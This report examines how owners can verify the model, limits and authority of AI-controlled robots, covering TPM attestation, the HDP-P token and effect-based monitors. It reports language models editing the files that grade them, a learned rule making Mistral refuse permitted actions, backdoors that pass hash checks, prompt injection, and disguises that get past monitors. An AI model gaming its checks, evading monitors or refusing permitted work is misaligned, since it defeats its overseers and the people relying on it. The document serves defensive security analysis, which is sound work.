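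A robot may also have a TPM that nothing uses. In *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of a Jetson Orin Nano found every register still at its default value and suspected that measured boot wasn't connected to the TPM. One forum post doesn't show how common this is, but a robot maker who copied those defaults into the approved list would get a match no matter what software was loaded.

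A routine software upgrade might also cause a verifier to reject a genuine robot. NVIDIA warns that moving from version 36.4.4 of Jetson's Linux software to 38.4 or later changes how the TPM generates one type of endorsement key, the key that proves the TPM is genuine. To avoid rejection, the maker must keep the old TPM software, switch to another type of key, or issue new certificates.

SecEdge sells its own firmware TPM for Jetson and advertises that it helps keep models encrypted and authenticated from the cloud to the device. That would make a model harder to copy or alter in transit, but a remote owner would still need a signed measurement to know which model the robot had loaded.

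### What a weight hash leaves out

Two robot arms can load the same weights file and behave differently if only one has the instruction "stop if anyone enters the aisle" in its prompt. The standing instructions rarely change, so the owner can hash them separately and put the text of each job in the signed action record.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file. A common type, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

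W′ = W + B × A,

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. They can still retrain the arm to grip harder or move differently, and the hash of the original file will match throughout. Zhang and colleagues list adding an adapter among the attacks their memory monitoring has to catch.

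Makers often change a model's numerical format, rounding its weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 so that it fits on a smaller computer. At 4 bits, the 14-gigabyte file shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes and has a different hash, so it needs its own approval. If the loader rounds the weights after hashing the original file, the hash still matches, even though the arm is running weights that the safety engineer may never have tested.

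Incorrect sensor calibration can also cause an error. If someone enters the camera's angle two degrees off, an object 1.5 metres away appears about 5 centimetres from its true position. An approved model could then miss the crate and hit the hand beside it.

When a model runs in the cloud, the robot has no weights file to hash. Messous and colleagues suggest a token that contains the model's name, which the verifier checks against a statement from the provider. The owner has to trust the provider not to change the model behind the name, unless the provider's servers can attest to which model they are running.

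The robot can measure each file it holds separately. Suppose the owner approves three models, two adapters, five sets of instructions and four calibrations. If the robot combined its measurements of one of each in a single register, the verifier would need 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 120 approved values. With an event log, the verifier needs only 14 approved hashes, plus rules for which ones may go together, because an adapter trained for one model could make another behave unpredictably. A robot that keeps learning needs another arrangement, because its weights soon stop matching any hash approved in advance.

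### Approved models can still be unsafe

A matching hash shows that the loader read the approved file. If someone hid a harmful behaviour in the model before the safety engineer approved it, every arm in the fleet will load that model and pass the check. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, argues that a software hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit".

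An approved model can also follow malicious instructions. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, some attacks hid instructions in the data that an agent read. The models resisted these attacks in about half the trials. Checking the model and prompt made almost no difference, because both were the approved versions. A robot that reads crate labels could face the same attack from a printed sticker.

An audit of a robot's model applies only to the conditions the engineer tested. The approved list should therefore link each hash to a test report that gives the numerical format, adapter, instructions, tool and calibration.

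## A token that names the robot, the model and the force limit

HDP-P, a draft specification from March 2026, puts a robot's hardware ID, a hash of its control model and its force limit into one signed authorisation token. The draft token for AI agents covered the model but had no force limit, and India's flight permits named a drone without identifying its software. Asiri Dalugoda of Helixar, a New Zealand company, wrote HDP-P. It extends Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP), which records who authorised an AI agent's task.

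Anyone may implement HDP-P for free, but Helixar has a commercial interest in it. The web version of the specification, Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), promotes Helixar as able to detect systems that lack this protection and invites readers to book a demo. The published test results come from the author's own simulations. The abstract of Dalugoda's paper on the research archive Zenodo reports that HDP-P stopped a simulated arm's unauthorised dangerous actions in under 100 milliseconds.

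### What the person signs

Common robot software such as ROS 2 can check that a computer belongs on the network, but not that a person approved the movement it is requesting. If one AI model plans a job and another turns the plan into motion, the arm receives a command with no verifiable link to anyone's instructions. HDP-P's answer is the Embodied Delegation Token. The specification's example is for a UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots, and contains:

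- the arm's serial number, SN-88421, and its workplace, assembly cell 3;
- a SHA-256 hash of the control model, with a flag stating that someone validated the model in simulation;
- four permitted actions (pick, place, open the gripper, close the gripper);
- two excluded zones, one for personnel and one around an electrical cabinet;
- a force ceiling of 50 newtons and a speed ceiling of 0.25 metres per second;
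- the highest permitted class of action, which is 1;
- a ban on passing the permission to other robots.

The token has one signature covering the robot, the model and the force limit, so changing any of them invalidates it. If the model and the force limit had separate permits, someone could pair a model tested at 50 newtons with a higher limit issued for a different model.

The example token has no field for the tool, the payload or the model's standing instructions, so a technician could replace a padded gripper with a blade and the token would still be valid. It lists the excluded zones only by name. Their coordinates must be stored somewhere else, and anyone who can edit those coordinates can move the personnel zone without changing the token.

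The example also has no expiry time, although HDP's format requires one. Helixar's *When AI Agents Control Physical Systems* (2026) describes a token that lasts five minutes and works on one device, which would limit what an attacker could do with a hijacked session.

### Four classes of irreversibility

HDP-P sorts actions by how hard they are to undo, and requires stronger approval for the ones that are harder to undo.

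| Class | Meaning | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor, holding a position | An ordinary HDP token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Picking and placing an object, opening a door | A valid Embodied Delegation Token |
| 2 | Normally irreversible | Cutting material, dispensing fluid | The token, plus the signer's confirmation just before the action |
| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | A surgical incision, high-force contact with living tissue | Explicit permission in the token, plus confirmation by a second authorised person |

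The class depends on the surroundings as well as the movement. In one of Helixar's hypothetical scenarios, a fast move towards a bay counts as class 2 because people are in it. The software therefore has to classify each action against the real workplace, because a simulation isn't enough.

Helixar's materials are inconsistent about the boundaries between classes. The specification puts picking and placing in class 1, but the company's article describes class 3 simply as physical actuation, which would include moving a crate. Helixar's demonstration treats a 50-newton request as a sign of class 3, yet the specification's example permits 50 newtons and bans class 3. The specification leaves open whether it or each industry should define the classes. Until someone decides, two suppliers could require different approvals for the same movement.

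Confirmations also take people's time. An arm that does one class 2 action a minute would need 480 confirmations in an eight-hour shift, and by the afternoon the operator might well be approving them without looking. If nobody confirms an action, the robot must make a safe stop. Someone could therefore stall it by withholding confirmation, so the specification requires the emergency stop to work independently of the authorisation system.

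Class 3 also has a record-keeping problem. An HDP token names only one person, so a second approval needs a second token linked to the first. The same link can also mean that a new token replaces an old one. The October version of the base protocol, Dalugoda's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), acknowledges this weakness. An investigator might be unable to tell from the tokens alone whether the second one recorded another approval of the same incision or replaced the first permission.

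### Five requests to one arm

Under the example token, the arm may move only if

signature valid AND hardware ID matches AND model hash matches AND action permitted AND zone not excluded AND force ≤ 50 N AND speed ≤ 0.25 m/s AND class ≤ 1.

The table applies this rule to five requests.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gripper at 30 newtons | Allowed | Every check passes |
| Close the gripper at 80 newtons | Refused | Over the force ceiling |
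| Close the gripper at 30 newtons on arm SN-88422 | Refused | Wrong hardware ID |
| Close the gripper at 30 newtons after a model update | Refused | Wrong model hash |
| Place a bearing by pressing it into its housing at 40 newtons | Refused | Class 2, over the class ceiling |

The hardware ID check works only if the arm can prove its identity. A serial number isn't proof, because the second arm's software could also report SN-88421. The specification recommends tying the ID to a security chip or similar hardware, but doesn't yet define a format for the proof.

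The model hash check protects against a swapped model, but it also stops the arm after a legitimate update. Each token names one arm, so an owner who updates 200 arms needs 200 new tokens. A script could sign them all in seconds, but the signatures would then be weak evidence that a person had considered each arm's task and limits.

The last request is less clear-cut. *hdp-physical*, Helixar's Python package for checking these tokens, lists press-fitting as class 2. The example token has a ceiling of class 1, but it also has a setting that requires confirmation for class 2. The ceiling should decide, because the specification requires rejection when any check fails. The confirmation setting would then matter only in a token with a higher ceiling. A programmer who read the example differently might write software that asks the operator to confirm, which would let the operator override the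 signed limit.

### What the published code checks

In Helixar's *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo*, Google's Gemma model plans the movements of a simulated arm. Gemma turns a written task into a request that specifies a zone, force and speed. A guard program then makes six checks: the token's signature, the ban on class 3, the class ceiling, the excluded zones, a force limit of 35 newtons and a speed limit of 0.4 metres per second. In the demo's attack, inserted text makes Gemma request 50 newtons at 2 metres per second in an area where people work. The guard blocks the request at the second check.

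The six checks cover neither the hardware ID nor the model hash. A guard that made only these checks would allow the third and fourth requests in the table. The Python package's list of checks also omits both. Its example code gives the guard the requested action, the token and the public key, but no measurement of the running model. Helixar describes the hardware and model checks as part of the design, so a buyer should test a real installation with the wrong arm and the wrong model.

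The package's documentation also overstates what the signature check does. According to the documentation, this first check would catch an unsigned command from a model under attack. In the example code, however, only the token is signed, not the command. An attacker who misleads the model doesn't need to alter the token, so the signature check would still pass. This is consistent with the demonstration, where the attack passes the signature check and fails at the ban on class 3.

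### Requested force and measured force

The guard in the demonstration compares the force limit with a number that Gemma supplies. This stops a request for 80 newtons, but it doesn't measure how hard the arm pushes. If the warehouse arm from the collision example, with the same reduced mass μ and chest stiffness k, hit a worker at the token's speed limit, the peak force would be

F = v × √(μk) = 0.25 × √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 144 newtons.

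That is nearly three times the token's force limit, even though the arm stayed within the speed limit. To keep the impact below 50 newtons, the arm could move at no more than about 0.087 metres per second. The example doesn't specify whether its 50 newtons apply to gripping, pushing or collisions, so whoever writes the token has to work out which speed goes with which force.

HDP-P is also limited by how often it runs its checks. They take place in the planning software, which works on a scale of 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a robot's low-level control loop typically runs at least 1,000 times a second. Between checks, 10 to 100 control cycles can pass, and at 0.25 metres per second the arm moves 2.5 to 25 millimetres. In the collision example, the force peaks 36 milliseconds after contact, so with checks 100 milliseconds apart, the arm could hit someone and reach its peak force before the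 next check.

By design, the specification keeps its checks out of the fast loop and leaves physical protection to other systems, so the arm still needs a separate safety controller. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at the company Xspark AI and several universities, recommends that the control model have no direct way to override force and collision protection.

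HDP-P requires the software to write each log entry before the arm moves, which preserves a record even if the power fails during the movement. But an entry written beforehand can contain only the requested force. To find out what the arm actually did, an investigator would need a second entry with the sensor readings.

### Software that classifies its own actions

In HDP-P, the same planning software checks the token, classifies the action and writes the log. An intruder who controls that software could label a cutting action as a sensor reading, or skip the checks and send commands straight to the motors. The token would remain valid because the intruder would not need to change it.

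Software can also misclassify actions by mistake. According to the survey, the same command can have different consequences depending on the surroundings, so the command alone doesn't show whether the action is acceptable. Placing a metal block on a bench is class 1, but if someone's hand is on the bench, the same movement could crush the hand. Software that classifies actions by the word "place" alone can't tell the two cases apart.

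A safer arrangement would put the final check in a separate controller that switches power to the motors. That controller could work out the class from the tool, the target and its own sensors, and treat anything it didn't recognise as class 3. Barak Or, founder and chief executive of the company STATE16, likewise argues in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) that the final authority over a movement should include rules outside the model that people can inspect.

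### A backdoor with an approved hash

The specification lists tampering during training among its four main threats and presents the model hash as the defence. However, the hash can only detect changes made after the owner computes it. Suppose a company finishes training a model on Monday, and the owner hashes it and signs a token on Wednesday. If an attacker replaces the model on Thursday, the hash no longer matches and the arm stays still. But if the attacker added a backdoor on Tuesday, the owner signed the hash of the altered model, and every later check will pass.

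The specification describes this threat as a model that behaves correctly in simulation and misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears in the real world. Such a model could pass its simulation tests, so the token's validation flag would be accurate even though the model was dangerous. To find the backdoor, the owner would need records of where the training data came from and tests that happened to include the trigger.

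The token's other limits still apply to a model with a backdoor. If the checks run outside the model, the model can't get approval to apply 80 newtons or enter an excluded zone, but it can still do anything the token allows.

### Misleading an approved model

An attacker can also mislead the model through its input without changing its file, so the hash still matches. According to the survey, known methods include malicious text in the robot's surroundings, conflicting commands and specially designed visual patterns. The guard receives only the resulting request, and the table shows how it would handle several such requests under the example token.

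| What the misled model requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Grip a part at 80 newtons | Refused |
| Move into the personnel zone | Refused, if the zone map is correct |
| Cut a part | Refused, because cutting is not a permitted action |
| Send an order to a neighbouring arm | Refused |
| Put a faulty part in the box for approved parts | Allowed |
| Move the same part back and forth all afternoon | Allowed |
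| Open the gripper while holding a part above someone's foot | Allowed, unless the software notices the foot |

The gripper request could cause harm without exceeding the force or speed limits. Opening the gripper takes little force, and the arm needn't move. But a part that falls one metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second, nearly 18 times the token's speed ceiling. The guard would refuse the request only if its classifier had information that a person was underneath and raised the class.

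The example token includes the person's purpose in plain words, "Pick and place parts in assembly cell 3," but none of the demonstration's six checks compares a request with it. A comparison wouldn't help much here anyway, because putting a faulty part in the wrong box would still fit that description.

Dalugoda's *HDP* (2026), the original paper on the base protocol, left each application to judge whether an action matches its authorised purpose. The October draft goes further and states that HDP doesn't detect or prevent attacks of this kind. HDP records the person's request beside each agent's interpretation of it, so that someone can compare them later. That comparison could help to explain a box of faulty parts, but it would come too late to prevent a foot injury.

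A narrower token would stop more of these requests. If the token named the part, the bin it comes from and the box it goes to, the arm could refuse to put the part in the wrong box. The owner would then have to issue tokens more often, and would still need to anticipate the error.

Rules that take account of the situation can also help. According to Or's review, RoboGuard, which applies such rules to robots run by language models, reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. Even at 2.5%, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 25 times.

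### What else to check before the robot moves

A token shows what someone permitted when they signed it, but the workplace may have changed since then. According to Or, a robot's controls should establish four things before each movement:

- whether the robot's information about its surroundings is reliable;
- whether the movement is physically feasible;
- whether it complies with the limits of the task and the site;
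- whether someone could reconstruct the decision afterwards.

HDP-P deals mainly with the last two. Or's example of a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle shows why the others matter. The distance the robot needs to stop is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is its speed, τ the delay before it brakes, a its deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres of free space, it shouldn't proceed at that speed. A token with a ceiling of 1.5 metres per second would permit the movement. The robot would have to slow to about 1.04 metres per second to stop within the space.

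Worse, the robot may not detect that it lacks the space. If an outdated map shows an empty aisle, the model can propose the movement with high confidence, and the low-level controller can accept it. All the software keeps running normally while the robot acts on false information, which is why Or calls this a silent failure.

The survey adds conditions, such as whether the robot is in good working order, whether the required supervisor is present and whether a safe fallback is available. It also allows answers other than yes or no. For instance, a robot near a person might get permission to continue at reduced speed. A plain refusal can be dangerous if the robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot, and the right response may be to put the load down first. HDP-P requires implementers to define what a safe stop means for their robot.

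*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes collecting the evidence for each high-risk action from independent sources, using software releases and medical prescriptions as examples. The same method might work on the warehouse arm as follows.

1. The model's software asks to make a lift, and an authorisation server issues a random ID for that request.
2. The floor scanner signs a statement that nobody is within two metres, and a load sensor signs the crate's weight. Each statement includes the ID and a short expiry time.
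3. The server checks the signatures, IDs and expiry times, then applies fixed rules. If any statement is missing, it refuses.
4. If everything passes, the server issues a permit for that lift only.

The model's software can collect the statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the sensors' keys. The method would catch the wrong payload, which HDP-P's example token has no field for. A faulty or compromised sensor could still sign a false statement, and the method wouldn't stop someone from splitting a harmful job into steps that are each permitted.

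The statements also have to be recent. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the two metres in 1.25 seconds, so the scanner's statement would need to expire sooner than that. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that collecting several statements takes time and may add too much overhead for routine operations. An owner might therefore require several statements for the heaviest lifts and rely on the safety controller for the rest.

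A refusal also has to arrive before the movement begins. For this reason, Or proposes measuring how many unsafe requests a guard stops in time, separately from how many it identifies. If a guard identifies 95 out of 100 unsafe requests but 20 of its refusals arrive late, it stops only 75 in time.

### The October change to HDP

On 6 October 2026, Dalugoda revised the base protocol in a way that conflicts with HDP-P. The new draft makes an HDP token a record for auditors and forbids services from allowing or refusing an action because of it, so a missing or invalid token is something for an auditor to note. HDP-P requires every HDP-P token to be a valid HDP token, and it requires the robot to refuse an action if the token fails its checks. A robot that used HDP-P tokens as intended would therefore break the new rule.

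The change followed a review by Alan Karp, who objected that checking tokens before an action adds a second access-control system alongside the existing one. This gives attackers another target, and the existing system may not be designed to handle refusals from the new one, for example if a robot arm lost its permission halfway through a lift.

The new draft also removes functions that HDP-P relies on. The original protocol rejected tokens that had expired or belonged to another session. The new draft only records the expiry time, and HDP has no way to revoke a token. HDP-P still calls for revocation, with a check immediately before each class 2 or class 3 action.

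Dalugoda could keep HDP-P on the older version of HDP, or move the hardware ID, model hash and limits into an ordinary authorisation token and use HDP only for the audit record. The second option would probably be better, because the robot would have one system for granting permission and the token would keep the useful combination of fields. The October draft mentions chains of physical commands as a possible separate use of its record format, without giving details. The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing as a standard, and it expires on 9 April 2027.

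## Robots whose models keep learning

If a robot's model keeps learning on the job, its weights soon stop matching the approved hash. If the warehouse arm retrains every night on the day's failed lifts, its weights are different by morning, and the verifier rejects the arm even though nobody has tampered with it. An HDP-P token would also stop the arm.

Researchers are already building such robots. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that retrains its control model while doing its assigned work. Before adopting a new version, it tests the skills targeted for improvement, the skills it already had, and its overall success. Other robots add to a library of skills. NVIDIA's ASPIRE writes control programs based on its own attempts and keeps the ones that pass its tests. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report in *Governable Individuals* that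 this raised its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31%.

A verifier that accepts whatever hash the arm reports each morning would also accept a model that an intruder installed overnight. Reviewing every version by hand is hardly practical, because 200 arms that each learn separately every night would produce 73,000 new hashes a year.

### A hash of the robot's authority

Qin and colleagues propose identifying a robot by the hash of a statement of its authority instead of by its weights. The operator fixes the statement when the robot enters service. The table lists the statement's eight parts, with examples for the warehouse arm.

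| Part | Example for the warehouse arm |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Move crates from the conveyor to loading bay 2 |
| Prohibitions | Never carry a load over a person |
| Limit of authority | Push with at most 80 newtons |
| Skills | Grasp, lift, place |
| Types of memory | Crate positions, but no pictures of workers |
| Permitted bodies | This arm and one spare |
| Update keys | The safety engineer's public key |
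| Audit rules | Log every refused action |

The weights can change every night without affecting this hash, so an untampered arm no longer fails its check after an update. But the hash also stays the same if an intruder swaps the model. The hash doesn't identify a particular machine either, so each arm still needs a device identity.

### What the robot may change alone

The robot may make changes that the statement allows, and it records them in a signed log. Changes that widen its authority need the operator's signature.

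| Change | Operator's signature needed? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on its own experience | No |
| Adding a skill that stays within the limits | No |
| Importing another robot's signed skill that stays within the limits | No |
| Giving up a permission | No |
| Gaining a permission or a new type of action | Yes |
| Moving to a different body | Yes |
| Switching to another supplier's model | Yes |

The arm could therefore lower its own force limit from 80 newtons to 60, but it would need a signature to raise it back to 80. This is a sensible default, although an intruder could make the arm useless by lowering the limit too far.

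The group's papers are less clear about how to handle new skills. *Governable Individuals* lets the robot add a skill within its limits without changing the hash, but it also includes the list of skills in the statement and requires a signature to extend that list. In an earlier design, *ICAN-Deploy* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026), adding a skill changes the identity hash, while updating an existing skill doesn't. Anyone building the system would have to choose one rule.

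### Judging an action by its effect

A monitor outside the control model enforces the statement. It intercepts each action the model proposes, works out what the action would do, and allows it only if

every effect of the action is within the limits of the statement.

The action's name doesn't matter. If the model proposes a "gentle nudge" at 110 newtons, the monitor should treat it as a 110-newton push.

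The monitor also has to check combinations of actions. Reading a password and sending a network message may each be permitted, but sending the password over the network shouldn't be. Similarly, the arm may be allowed to carry a crate across an aisle and to open its gripper, but not to do both at once with someone underneath.

In a companion report, *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers prove a bound on the chance that the robot ever exceeds its authority:

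P(any action exceeds the limits) ≤ P(the monitor misjudges an action) + P(something bypasses the monitor) + P(someone defeats the hash or signature).

The bound doesn't depend on what the model has learned, as long as the model can't alter the statement, the monitor or the signing keys. A badly trained model might repeatedly propose dangerous actions, but the monitor would apply the same limits to each one.

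However, even rare monitor errors become likely over many actions. If the monitor has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly allowing an action, and the arm proposes 10,000 actions a day, the chance of at least one such error is about 1% per day. Over a year it is about 97%, if the errors are independent.

### A skill that asks for more force

Suppose the arm learns that pushing at 110 newtons frees crates jammed on the conveyor, but its statement allows only 80. The request would go through these steps.

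1. The arm saves the new movement as a skill called "free jammed crate".
2. The skill declares what it needs. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, describe a format for this declaration, which covers sensors, motors, permissions (including force) and what to do if the skill fails.
3. The arm's software compares the declaration with the statement. Since 110 is more than 80, it doesn't install the skill.
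4. The operator receives a request to raise the limit. Before agreeing, the safety engineer should recalculate what a 110-newton push could do to a worker.
5. If the operator agrees, they sign the old hash, the old and new statements, the reason, the time and a nonce. The arm's identity hash changes, and the log shows who raised the limit.
6. If the operator refuses, the arm can look for a way to free the crate with 80 newtons or less.

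The operator's signature doesn't change the limit in the arm's separate safety controller. If that limit is also 80 newtons, the engineer must raise it too, or the controller will stop the push.

The skill might declare 70 newtons and then request 110. The comparison in step 3 would miss this, so the monitor has to check the force again when the skill runs. The same applies to rules the robot derives from experience. In an example from *Governable Individuals*, a robot learns a harmless lesson, to grip lower on a glass shelf that flexes. It would exceed its authority if it generalised this into a rule to override its grip limits whenever it is uncertain.

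An update to an existing skill is easier to miss. If a new version of "grasp" squeezes at 75 newtons instead of 40, it would press harder on a worker's hand caught in the grip, but it stays under the limit and needs no signature. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such a change is "invisible to identity yet real to physics".

There is little evidence yet that the permission check in step 3 prevents real failures. Qin and colleagues tested whether declarations could predict documented faults between robot software modules. The declarations predicted 10 of 32 faults in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, but none of the documented faults involved permissions.

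### Thirty-two attacks on the monitor

The main experiment in the companion report tested whether an attacker could disguise a forbidden action. The researchers tried to produce each of four forbidden effects in eight ways, for a total of 32 attacks. The effects were changing the file that grades the agent's work, reading a secret, changing the agent's policy, and tampering with its log. Some attacks gave the action a harmless name, and others reached the forbidden file through an alias.

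| What the monitor checked | Attacks wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| The action's name and stated purpose | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Forbidden text in the request | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| The file that the given path leads to | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| The file that the program opens as it runs | 0 of 32 |

The third monitor missed two disguises. In one, the attacker wrote to a temporary file and then renamed it. In the other, a helper program opened the forbidden file only after it started running, which exploits the time-of-check gap. The last monitor caught both because it followed the program as it ran.

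This is good evidence for checking effects instead of names, but weak evidence that the last monitor is reliable. Each monitor had the same result for all four effects, so the experiment amounts to eight distinct tests. When the researchers built the last monitor, they already knew that the helper program defeated the earlier ones. An attacker who knows how the last monitor works might find a ninth disguise. For example, the monitor tracks files opened within one process and would need an extension to follow other programs that the process starts.

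A second experiment showed why an agent might attempt such actions even without an attacker. Two small language models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, had to repair faulty code and were repeatedly told that it was still failing. Without a monitor, the Mistral model edited the file used to grade it in 27% of runs, and the Qwen model did so in 31%. On its worst task, each model did this in all 12 runs. None of these edits produced a passing result. With the monitor, no forbidden edit went through, and Qwen's honest success on one task rose from 9 of 12 runs to all 12.

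### Detecting a swap from behaviour

Because the statement's hash doesn't cover the weights, the owner needs another way to detect a swapped model, such as asking the model a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Qin and colleagues tried this with 24 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as planning, spatial reasoning and when to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers in all three repetitions, so the test couldn't have detected a swap between them.

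The test was too easy to separate two capable models. The right answer was option A all 24 times, and both models always chose it, so a program that only printed "A" would have matched them. The researchers rightly draw the broader conclusion that any fixed test covers only the behaviour it examines, but other researchers have designed much better tests.

*KBF* (2026) tests models with questions about facts at the edge of their knowledge, where models differ most. It detected all 155 model substitutions its developers tried, with no false alarms. It also found that seven of 28 services that resell access to AI models didn't match the model they advertised. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a few hundred requests to detect providers that substituted another model in only 10% of answers.

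These tests work less well against someone who prepares for them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how a provider could train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests can detect accidental changes but are much weaker proof of a model's identity when the provider is determined to deceive.

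A robot's answers may change as it learns. If the warehouse arm gives three new answers on Tuesday, the owner can't tell from those answers alone whether it learned something on Monday night or someone replaced its model. The tests above examine language models, so they might suit the model that plans the arm's jobs better than the one that moves its joints.

### Teaching a model its limits

If a model reliably learned its operator's limits, the monitor would matter less. Qin and colleagues tested whether three small models could learn such limits. The models chose what a robot should do in short written scenarios. After the system refused some of a model's choices, the model summarised the refusals as a general rule. The researchers then gave it that rule in new scenarios with different forbidden actions.

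| Model | Forbidden choices without a rule | With the model's own rule | With a rule from mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen | 43% | 26% | 22% |
| Phi | 55% | 43% | 28% |

The rules seemed to help, but the control in the last column suggests that the models hadn't learned the reasons for the refusals. The researchers kept the same refused actions but shuffled the explanations, and the resulting rules worked as well or better. They also tested each model on only seven new scenarios, too few for the improvement to be statistically significant.

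Another test included permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones. Mistral's rule cut its forbidden choices from 86% to 11%, but it also made the model avoid 26% of the permitted actions. A general instruction to be careful caused no unnecessary refusals. A warehouse arm that learned a similar rule might refuse to lift a safe crate because it looked like a dangerous one.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes in this test, with or without a rule. That is encouraging, but the test was too easy to show whether teaching them a rule would help in harder cases. The small models received their rules as text and their weights didn't change, so the experiment also doesn't show how well retraining would teach them a limit.

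### From files to robots

All 32 attacks targeted files, and none involved a robot. The tested version either granted or withheld each permission. The proof also allows graded limits, such as a force limit of 80 newtons, but the experiments didn't include any.

Judging a movement's physical effects is harder than tracking whether a program opens a file, because the effects depend on the surroundings. HDP-P's classes of action raise the same difficulty. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a monitor that never underestimates an action's effects, and that nobody can build one for every possible program. They suggest restricting the robot to a set of actions whose effects a monitor can follow.

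The same group's results with simulated robots were less perfect. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a monitor stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions across 1,000 trials. When conditions changed during a task, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the monitor and 100% without it. A separate safety controller would still have to handle the remaining cases.

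The operator is another weak point. As with HDP-P's confirmations, too many requests could lead them to sign without reading. If each of 200 arms asked for one new permission a day and each request took two minutes to assess, the operator would spend six hours and forty minutes a day on them. Qin and colleagues suggest a simpler approval for routine requests within a range agreed in advance. The operator could also set the original limits so tight that the arm can't use much of what it learns, or so loose that it rarely has to ask for permission.

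The researchers disclose that they built AEROS, the robot software they present as an example of the proposal, and advise readers to take that stake into account. For the experiment, they built a separate monitor, which stopped all 32 attacks but isn't part of AEROS. They know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole working life under the proposed system.

### Freezing the model between updates

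The main alternative is to keep the model fixed while the robot works, and to test and approve each new version before using it. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends version control for learning that changes a model's weights, along with tests to check that the new version hasn't lost old abilities. The arm could still collect experience every day, but a copy of the model would learn from it. The weight hash would then stay valid between updates.

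*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of handling updates on a simulated robot arm: keeping the original skills, installing every update immediately, and installing only updates that passed a series of checks. Some updates were deliberately faulty. The table shows the results after six rounds of updates.

| | Original skills | Every update | Checked updates |
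|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Checking updates prevented the unsafe activations, but the arm's task success rose by only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.4 when it installed every update. That is about a quarter of the improvement, though the researchers describe it as most of the benefit. Success varied so much between runs that the difference between checked and unchecked updates could be due to chance.

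The first stage of checks caught 18 of the 24 faulty updates and accepted all 18 good ones. Later stages ran the new version in isolation, then alongside the old one without letting it control the arm. Running the two side by side revealed problems that the isolated tests had missed. If an update still caused trouble after installation, the system tried to restore the old version, which worked in 79.8% of cases. In the other cases, the arm would need a safe way to stop.

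Approving every version also takes time. Qin and colleagues estimate that a fleet of a million self-driving vehicles updated weekly would have a million identity changes a week, and that revalidation typically takes hours to days. But if all the vehicles receive the same update, the certifier can approve one hash for all of them. Approval becomes impractical mainly when each robot learns something different. A fleet owner could avoid this by training one new model for all the robots on their combined experience, though it would be less adapted to each site.

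According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components in the EU that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The testing company Intertek warns that this could include some models whose weights have been frozen.

The two approaches work better together for the warehouse arm. The owner could freeze the model during the day, test a retrained copy at night, and have the test server sign the new hash if the copy passes. The operator would sign only changes to the statement, such as a higher force limit. In the morning, the verifier would check the arm's device key, the weight hash and the statement's hash. It would reject a model that an intruder had loaded onto the arm, but not one that had learned something harmful and still passed the tests.

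## Secure hardware whose keys were extracted

In the morning check on the warehouse arm, the verifier relies on a private key in the arm's security chip. Someone who copied that key could compute

s = Sign(private key, approved model hash + approved configuration hash + nonce)

on a laptop while the arm ran a different model with a higher force limit. The signature would be valid and the hashes would match the approved list. The nonce wouldn't help, because the thief could sign each new one as it arrived.

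Copying a key out of a chip often takes physical access, which guards and locked doors make difficult in a data centre, but a household robot spends years in its owner's home and a delivery robot works among strangers. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the same problem in cars, where the owner has unlimited time and can buy spare units. Equipment that can make a chip skip a security check by disturbing its power supply costs as little as tens of dollars. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar machines, rates devices in open environments as highly susceptible to physical attacks, including ones that recover encryption keys.

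### Three attacks on server memory

Server processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts the program's data before it is sent to the memory modules. In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks on these TEEs. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

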